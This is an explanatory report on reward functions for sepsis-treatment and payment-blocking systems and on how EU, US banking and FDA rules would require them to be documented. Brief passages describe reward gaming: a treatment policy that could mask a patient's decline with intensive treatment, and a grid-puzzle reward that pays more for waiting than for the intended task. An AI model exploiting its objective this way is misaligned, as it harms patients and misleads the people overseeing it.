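Experiments with doctors have mostly studied doses rather than inferred rewards. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and studied whether clinicians accept its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to measure how its advice affects prescriptions. Because the AI Clinician's reward is hand-designed, neither experiment can show whether doctors would recognise an inferred reward as their own goal. Researchers could test this by showing doctors pairs of patient histories and checking whether they prefer the one with the higher inferred reward.

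In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) learn a reward function from patients' discharge summaries. A language model reads each summary and scores the course of the illness from 1 to 5. The researchers then use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula to train a neural network to give higher total rewards to patients with higher scores. Training compares patients in pairs, and a pair counts for more if the scores are further apart and the summaries contain more information about sepsis. The data covered 25,370 intensive-care stays, and three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries to check the language model's scores.

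The team trained every policy with the same algorithm, so differences between them come from the rewards. It estimated that the learned reward led to more days without organ support and faster recovery from shock than rewards based only on outcomes, with about the same mortality. But doctors write these summaries after they know the outcome, and the summaries cover the whole hospital stay, while the reward covers at most 72 hours. The scale also gives a death after a long, largely irreversible illness a score of 2 and a rapid, possibly preventable death a score of 1, which is a value judgement that an auditor should raise with clinicians and families.

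Having a language model assign the rewards directly worked less well in *medR* (2026). These rewards varied more and produced policies that optimised for survival without accounting for the burden of treatment or gaps in the data, probably partly because the researchers had forced each patient's rewards to add up to an indicator of survival. They also found that the model, which was given the outcome, tended to assign unfounded good or bad scores to every earlier step. *medR*'s own reward penalises high doses because a system could otherwise use intensive treatment to mask a patient's decline.

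Other recent systems keep the older formulas. *medDreamer* (2025) learns its own model of how patients change but still rewards improvements in SOFA and lactate. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language model to choose treatments, using the same SOFA and lactate weights as the second design in the table. It also subtracts 10 for breaking sepsis guidelines, then divides the total by 10 and limits the result to between −2 and 2, so every total below −20 receives the same reward.

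### How much has reached patients

Very little of this work has reached patients. Zhao's review found that most studies in the field use past records and that few test a system prospectively, on new patients. Festor and colleagues describe the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it is. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (November 2026) states that returns on its sepsis benchmark "are not clinical evidence". It also cautions that a rarely given treatment isn't necessarily unsafe; the records contain too few cases to judge it.

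One intermediate step is to test staff with simulated patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* did this with safe and unsafe recommendations that an independent panel of specialists had checked. It notes that even a good policy must sometimes differ from doctors' decisions to improve on current practice, and that without an explanation, doctors can't easily tell a better recommendation from a dangerous one.

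Systems that only detect sepsis are further along. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a prospective study of an alert called TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't, although the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. A widely used competitor, the Epic Sepsis Model, detected only 33% of cases in an independent test, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

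A treatment system would also need its inputs in time. The database used to train the AI Clinician records laboratory results at the time of sampling, so some of them would not yet have been available to the doctors. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes a study that tried to move the system to emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

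## What regulators require and which records would meet it

eBay's 2026 reward program sets a lower risk-score limit for guests. If a company blocks a guest's payment under that limit, it can truthfully explain that the guest's score was too high, but this does not justify the limit itself. Most legal rights to an explanation cover only the decision. A company that must justify the objective behind the decision usually has to do so to a regulator, under rules that apply to fewer systems.

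### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own system is both provider and deployer.

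*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time.

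Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the act applies only once the company significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amended text does not define a significant change. A new reward function probably changes the design, because Annex IV of the amended act lists what a system optimises for among its design specifications. It is less clear whether retraining on newer data with the same reward does. To rely on the exemption, a lender would have to show which reward it used before the date, which requires version records that the act does not yet oblige it to keep.

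A system that only blocks fraudulent payments is probably not high-risk. Recital 58, one of the act's explanatory passages, exempts systems provided for by Union law to detect fraud in financial services, and Annex III's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission interprets these categories in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a system is not high-risk if its main purpose is fraud detection. Anti-money-laundering systems are usually not high-risk either, unless the company also intends them to assess creditworthiness.

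The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system as high-risk if it flags public benefit claims for possible fraud, even when a case handler makes the final decision, because a flag can delay a claim or lead to its refusal.

According to the same page, a system that segments customers for marketing falls outside the credit-scoring category if it is separate from the credit assessment. But if a lender feeds a customer embedding into its credit score, the embedding probably becomes part of the high-risk system, and the lender would have to document it there. A bank that reuses a fraud model's representation for lending would therefore probably take on new duties, even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

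### What the provider has to document

Annex IV sets out the technical documentation, and four articles are also relevant to rewards and representations: Article 12 on logs, Article 13 on instructions, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 86 on explanations. None of them uses the term "reward function", so the last two columns are an interpretation of the text.

| Provision | Who owes it to whom | The reward | The representation |
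|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Provider to the authorities | Covered, as what the system is designed to optimise for | Covered in part, through design, data and outside tools |
| Article 12 | Provider builds the logging into the system | Only if it changes during use | Only if it changes during use |
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Not required | Covered in part, through input specifications |
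| Article 14 | Provider to the deployer's staff | Not required | Only as far as staff need it to interpret outputs |
| Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | Probably not | Only if it helps to explain the main elements of a decision |

Annex IV comes closest to requiring documentation of the reward itself. The provider must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the general logic of the algorithms, and the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions. The terms of the Mastercard reward have stated reasons, so a developer could write most of this in a paragraph. For a generated reward, the developer can print the program, but saying that the search kept it because it scored best only describes how the constants arose, without giving a rationale for them.

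The word "designed" lets a provider truthfully report what a reward was intended to do without disclosing its formula, and the two can differ. The grid puzzle's reward was designed to make an agent pick up a pyramid, but the printed formula gives more reward for waiting in front of it. An authority that wants to know what training favoured should ask for the intention, the formula, and a calculation of which behaviour receives the most reward under that formula.

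For a reward model trained on human comparisons, Annex IV also requires the provider to describe where the training data came from and how people labelled them, which would cover the annotators' instructions. The provider must describe any third-party pre-trained systems and how it used them. This matters because reward models inherit preferences from the language models that developers build them on, as Christian and colleagues found. The requirement on pre-trained systems should also cover a language model that wrote a reward program, even if that model no longer runs in the finished system.

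The list does not mention prompts, search logs or rejected candidates. A regulator could argue that they are part of "the methods and steps performed for the development", and a provider could reply that a short description of the search is enough. The requirement for test evidence is firmer, because the provider must include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. At least one person must therefore sign the evidence for a generated reward. Small and medium-sized companies may provide all this information in a simplified form.

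Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and substantial modifications. Such logs could show which version of a policy blocked a payment last March, but not why a developer chose its reward the year before. If a developer switched rewards halfway through training, as in the RHyVE experiments, the switch would appear only in the training records. The act requires companies to keep technical documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months. A company that deletes its logs after six months may still have the full documentation of its reward but be unable to connect it to a disputed decision.

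Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider could question staff, as in the experiments with simulated cars, to test whether its interpretation tools help them meet these requirements. The results would be better evidence of understanding than a record that the staff attended training.

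Since the 2026 amendments, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the national authority that supervises AI systems. This power covers information created or maintained under the act. If the act does not require a search log, an equality body may have to rely on other laws to get one.

### What an affected person can ask for

Article 86 gives a person the right to have the deployer explain a decision based on an Annex III system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover Annex I products, so a patient could not use it to ask why a medical device recommended a dose unless the device also fell under Annex III.

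It is unclear whether people can already use this right. The 2026 amendments postponed three sections of the act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are among the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that no system falls under Article 86 until December 2027. The exemption for older systems might also block some requests after that date.

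*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. This requires more than a list of inputs, because someone challenging a decision needs to know which facts to dispute. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects the right to have limited practical effect because a similar right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right.

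Under the GDPR, a company that makes a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects must, on request, give the person affected meaningful information about the logic involved. In case C-203/22 (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

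Such an explanation is possible even when the representation is unreadable. In the earlier credit example, the score was three times the number of late payments minus the customer's years with the bank. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a score above 4. A customer with two late payments and one year at the bank scores 5 and is refused. One fewer late payment would have lowered the score to 2, and one more year would have lowered it to 4, so either change would have avoided the refusal. The second version of that system used the sum and difference of the inputs but gave each customer the same score as the first version, so the explanation would be identical. An auditor can check the explanation by changing the customer's record and running the system again.

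Explaining a decision by testing which changes would reverse it is harder when the input is a long purchase history. Changing one of 400 purchases may have no effect, and a list of 50 changes that together reverse the decision would tell the customer very little. The company could test larger groups of facts, such as all cash withdrawals, but it would have to choose the groups and find realistic replacement values.

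An explanation that a language model writes afterwards would also fail the court's "actually applied" test if it did not match the calculation, even if the customer found it convincing. A company that uses such explanations should keep the results of tests like the one with altered records. If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. A judge could see a reward function this way, but the ruling does not give the customer a general right to see it.

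Whether a blocked payment counts as a significant effect depends on the circumstances. A declined order for shoes probably does not qualify, but repeated blocks that leave someone unable to pay for rent or medicine might.

### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B obliges lenders to give applicants specific reasons when they refuse credit. The reasons must be the principal ones, and a lender may not simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a minimum score. The official commentary describes ways to select the reasons for a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed:

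| Factor (invented figures) | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Income | 30 | 33 | 3 |

The lender would give payment history as the main reason, followed by the length of the credit history. If the inputs are unnamed coordinates of an embedding, the same method might select "coordinate 212", which no applicant could understand or correct. The lender could instead replace each part of the raw record with typical values, recompute the embedding and measure how much the score changes. The result may depend on the order of the replacements, so the lender should fix the procedure in advance and apply it to every applicant.

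In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued a circular stating that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew that official interpretation in May 2025 but left the regulation's text unchanged, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changes to other parts of the regulation, especially liability for neutral rules that disadvantage one group.

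The notice requirements don't cover the reward function. Two lenders could give the same applicant the same reasons for refusal even if one trained its system to treat a default as five times as costly as a lost customer and the other as 20 times as costly. The second lender would refuse many more people, and no applicant could learn why from their notice. Regulation B also generally excludes refusals to authorise a purchase at the point of sale, so a buyer whose card payment is blocked usually has no right to a notice.

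States can add their own duties. Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the state delays it.

### Where a generated reward falls in bank supervision

The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011, and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices.

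The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, and rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. Regulators still expect banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything excluded.

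Suppose a bank has a language model write a reward program and trains a payment-blocking policy on it. The guidance does not address this case, so its scope here has to be inferred from the text. The language model falls outside the guidance because it is generative AI. The reward program, on its own, probably does too, because it is a few lines of deterministic arithmetic. The trained policy looks like a model in the guidance's sense, because it turns payment data into a probability of blocking and generates no text. It seems strained to exclude the policy as "agentic", a word the guidance does not define, just because it was trained by reinforcement learning, since the network only outputs a probability. The term would more plausibly cover a system that investigates payments and contacts customers by itself.

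If the policy is in scope, its reward is too, even if the reward would be excluded on its own. A bank that validates a model should assess whether it is conceptually sound, which includes documenting and examining the main modelling choices, assumptions and qualitative judgements. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the reward is the most important of these choices. A validator who excluded it as software would review the policy without knowing what the bank had trained it to do.

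A reward model trained on human comparisons fits the definition more easily than a reward program does, because it is complex and statistical and produces numerical estimates. Its status could still be disputed if the developer built it from a generative language model, even though the reward model produces only scores.

The Federal Reserve names interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as alternatives when a theoretical assessment is impractical. It does not specify which measures, so the bank has to defend its choice. For a reward program, the bank can calculate exactly, and with little effort, the fraud risk above which blocking earns the higher reward. Results from probes and sparse autoencoders need more care, because they can look convincing even for a random network. The bank could also train a policy on a simple hand-designed reward for comparison.

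The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who have enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. A second language model that reviews the reward could help find errors, but it has no influence in the bank to get them fixed. Banks should look for risks that several models share, as may happen when reward models for fraud, complaints and collections all started from the same language model.

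### Medical devices and planned changes

In the United States, medical device manufacturers answer to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on those recommendations. The AI Clinician would have trouble meeting this condition. An explanation such as "This patient is in group 412, where low doses had the best results" gives a doctor little to review. It would help to show how many patients in the group received each dose, how ill they were and how many survived, but a doctor might not have time to study this while a patient's blood pressure is falling.

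For software that counts as a medical device, an FDA draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe the model's features, how they selected them and any loss functions they used to optimise the model. A reward function has much the same role in reinforcement learning as a loss function has in ordinary training, so the manufacturer of a treatment system should expect to submit its reward function and a description of the patient state.

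Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The EU's Annex IV has a similar entry for changes a provider has determined in advance.

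A plan could cover retraining on newer patients with the same reward and the same patient state. Covering a search that keeps generating new rewards would be much harder, because the manufacturer could not describe a reward that does not exist yet. Even small changes need careful tests, since in the sepsis experiments by Lu and colleagues, a new random seed changed the recommended doses. A plan that required only a stable estimated return could have allowed this change. A better plan would include a fixed set of patient records and limit how much the recommended doses may change for each.

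### Who answers for a generated reward

Several organisations can contribute to one bad decision. Suppose a lender's credit system uses customer embeddings from one company and a reward program written by another company's language model. At the lender, developers accepted the program and the credit department chose the cut-off.

Because the embedding company supplies a part that runs inside the system, the amended AI Act requires it and the provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The provider should use this agreement to secure the right to run probes and erasure tests, since accuracy figures alone would not show whether the embedding encodes ethnicity. The duty does not apply to tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Breaching the duty can lead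 to a fine.

It is less certain that the duty applies to the language-model company. The duty covers models and tools that are "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, and a language model that wrote 20 lines of code during development may be neither. If so, the lender has to describe the model's role in its technical documentation without any special right to help from the company that made the model. The lender can manage without much help, because it has the program and can test it.

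A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, for example by using a marketing model to score loan applicants, becomes the provider in place of the original company. The original company must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender that overlooks such a clause could take on all of a provider's duties without getting any of this information.

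The developers who accept a generated reward are mainly responsible for it. Neither the language model nor the search can make a commitment to a regulator, and the act treats the reward as the provider's design choice, whoever or whatever wrote it. The Federal Reserve takes a similar position on vendor products. It expects a bank to understand their design and performance, and to justify any adjustments it makes, even if the bank does not receive the code or data behind them.

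When a deployer sets the cut-off, that choice can matter more than the reward. The deployer must also provide human oversight and, under Article 86, the explanation. The GDPR can shift part of this responsibility back to the company that produces the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that an agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily.

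When a decision turns out to be wrong, the lender can investigate by restoring the earlier version of one part at a time. If the system would have accepted the applicant with last year's cut-off, the credit department has to explain the new cut-off. If restoring the previous embedding reverses the decision, the lender should question the embedding's supplier. Sometimes restoring any one of several parts would reverse the decision, so the test doesn't always identify a single cause. The lender can run this test only if it has kept the earlier versions.

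### Reward Reports

The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022 bring much of this information together. They extend an older idea, short standard documents that describe a data set or a trained model, to systems whose behaviour depends on feedback. A report has six parts:

- details of the system and its owners
- what the designers want it to optimise, and which failures they foresee
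- who deploys it, whom it affects and how those people can seek redress
- the reward, the environment, the measurements and the algorithm
- how the designers evaluated it
- how they maintain it, including a log of changes and the events that require a new report

The last part is what mainly distinguishes the report from a document that a company writes once, before release. A reward can become unsuitable without any change to its code, because people respond to the system. For example, fraudsters may learn to split one large payment into several small ones, which a reward that gives little weight to small payments would miss. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want developers to revisit the report and compare what happened with what they expected.

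The proposal predates the common use of language models to write rewards. Its implementation section has room for the final formula, but a generated reward also needs a record of the prompts and the rejected candidates. No regulator discussed above requires a Reward Report by name, and completing one would not by itself prove compliance, but much of its content would be useful for Annex IV and for a bank's validation.

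### A file for one payment-blocking system

The following file is for an invented bank that uses a language model to write its reward function. The third column lists rules under which each entry would be useful, if those rules apply to the system. The American banking guidance and the GDPR are the most likely to apply to a system that only blocks payments. The AI Act would become relevant if the bank reused the system for credit decisions.

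| Entry | Contents | Where it would be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Reward version | Program 87, the full code, the discount factor and the results of test cases | Annex IV, SR 26-2 |
| Prompts and search log | The exact language model, every prompt, all 200 programs and their scores | Annex IV, SR 26-2 |
| Rejected candidates | Program 112, which the search ranked first | SR 26-2 |
| Approver and reasons | The head of payment risk, with a dated statement and an independent validator's objections | Annex IV, SR 26-2 |
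| Representation tests | Probes and erasure tests on the customer embedding | Annex IV, SR 26-2 |
| Cut-off | The value in use, who set it and when | GDPR, Article 86 |
| Monitoring triggers | Limits, sample sizes and who must act | SR 26-2, Annex IV |

**Reward version.** For a payment of amount A, program 87 gives A for blocking a fraud, −A for missing one, −0.25A for blocking a genuine payment and 0 for letting it through. If p is the probability of fraud, blocking earns more on average when

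p − 0.25(1 − p) > −p

which means when p is above 0.25/2.25, or 11.1%. The file records this threshold beside the code. It also records the results of a few hand-made cases. Blocking a $5,000 fraud should earn a thousand times as much as blocking a $5 one, and a test of this kind would have revealed that the dollar weighting in one of eBay's 2025 programs cancels out.

**Prompts and search log.** The bank keeps both the prompts and the programs that the language model wrote, because the prompts alone would not let an auditor reconstruct the search. A vendor may change or withdraw a model, and the same prompt can produce a different program the next day. The log also has to include the success measure, which in this search was the share of genuine payments that a policy wrongly blocked when the bank set the cut-off to catch 80% of fraudulent payments by value.

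**Rejected candidates.** On past data with 100,000 genuine payments a month, 20,000 of them from guests, the two leading programs produced these results:

| Genuine payments blocked per month | Program 112 | Program 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests | 380 (1.9%) | 220 (1.1%) |
| Established buyers | 220 (0.3%) | 480 (0.6%) |
| All buyers | 600 (0.6%) | 700 (0.7%) |

The search ranked program 112 above program 87 because it blocked fewer genuine payments overall. The bank rejected program 112 because it exceeded an internal limit of 1.5% for any group of buyers. Choosing program 87 instead means that each month 160 fewer guests and 260 more established buyers have a genuine payment blocked. Reasonable people could disagree about that choice, and someone who saw only program 87's code would not know that anyone had made it.

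**Approver and reasons.** The head of payment risk has to defend that choice and also the constant 0.25, which the language model supplied without a reason. Suppose the finance department estimates that wrongly blocking a buyer costs the bank between 15% and 35% of the payment in lost fees and business. The threshold for a constant c is c/(2 + c), so it would fall between 7.0% and 14.9%. The bank then trains one policy with each extreme. If the two policies rank payments in nearly the same order, the exact constant matters little, because the bank sets the cut-off separately. Otherwise, the approver needs a better estimate before signing.

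The independent validator's objections stay in the file even if the approver overrules them. If the file contained only the arguments for program 87, a supervisor would have little evidence of whether anyone had challenged it.

**Representation tests.** The policy also receives an embedding of each customer's past purchases. The bank wants to know whether the embedding encodes ethnicity, which the bank does not normally record. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added an article that allows companies to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, even for systems that are not high-risk. Companies may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice. They may not give other parties access to the sensitive data and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. An outside auditor may therefore have to design the test and let the bank run it.

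The file reports the probe's AUC alongside that of an untrained network on the same records. It also reports the difference between groups in wrongly blocked payments, which is what matters to customers, at the cut-off in use before and after erasing ethnicity. If erasure barely changes that difference, the bank should look for its cause elsewhere, such as in the fraud labels. The bank keeps the results and code after deleting the sensitive data so that it can repeat the test with a new sample.

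**Monitoring triggers.** The bank wants an alarm if wrongful blocks among guests rise from the expected 1.1% towards the limit of 1.5%. But it can't observe them directly, because nobody knows whether a blocked payment would have been fraudulent. It therefore lets through a random 5% of the guest payments that the system would have blocked, accepts the losses, and waits to see which were genuine. (It could exempt very large payments, but would then learn nothing about them.)

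With 20,000 genuine guest payments a month, a rate of 1.1% means 220 wrongful blocks, of which about 11 appear in the sample. At 1.5%, about 15 would appear. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of four, so a monthly alarm would be nearly useless. Over six months, the expected counts in the sample are 66 and 90. If the bank sets the trigger at 82, the probability of a false alarm is about 3% in any six-month period, and a true rise to 1.5% sets off the alarm about four times in five.

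The file names the person who must lower the number of blocks within a week of the trigger going off and decide whether to retrain. It also lists the events that require an immediate review: a new reward program, a new embedding, a changed cut-off, or a plan to use the scores for credit. The bank could detect a rise sooner by letting more payments through, but each additional payment might be fraudulent, so the approver has to decide how much risk to accept for an earlier warning.
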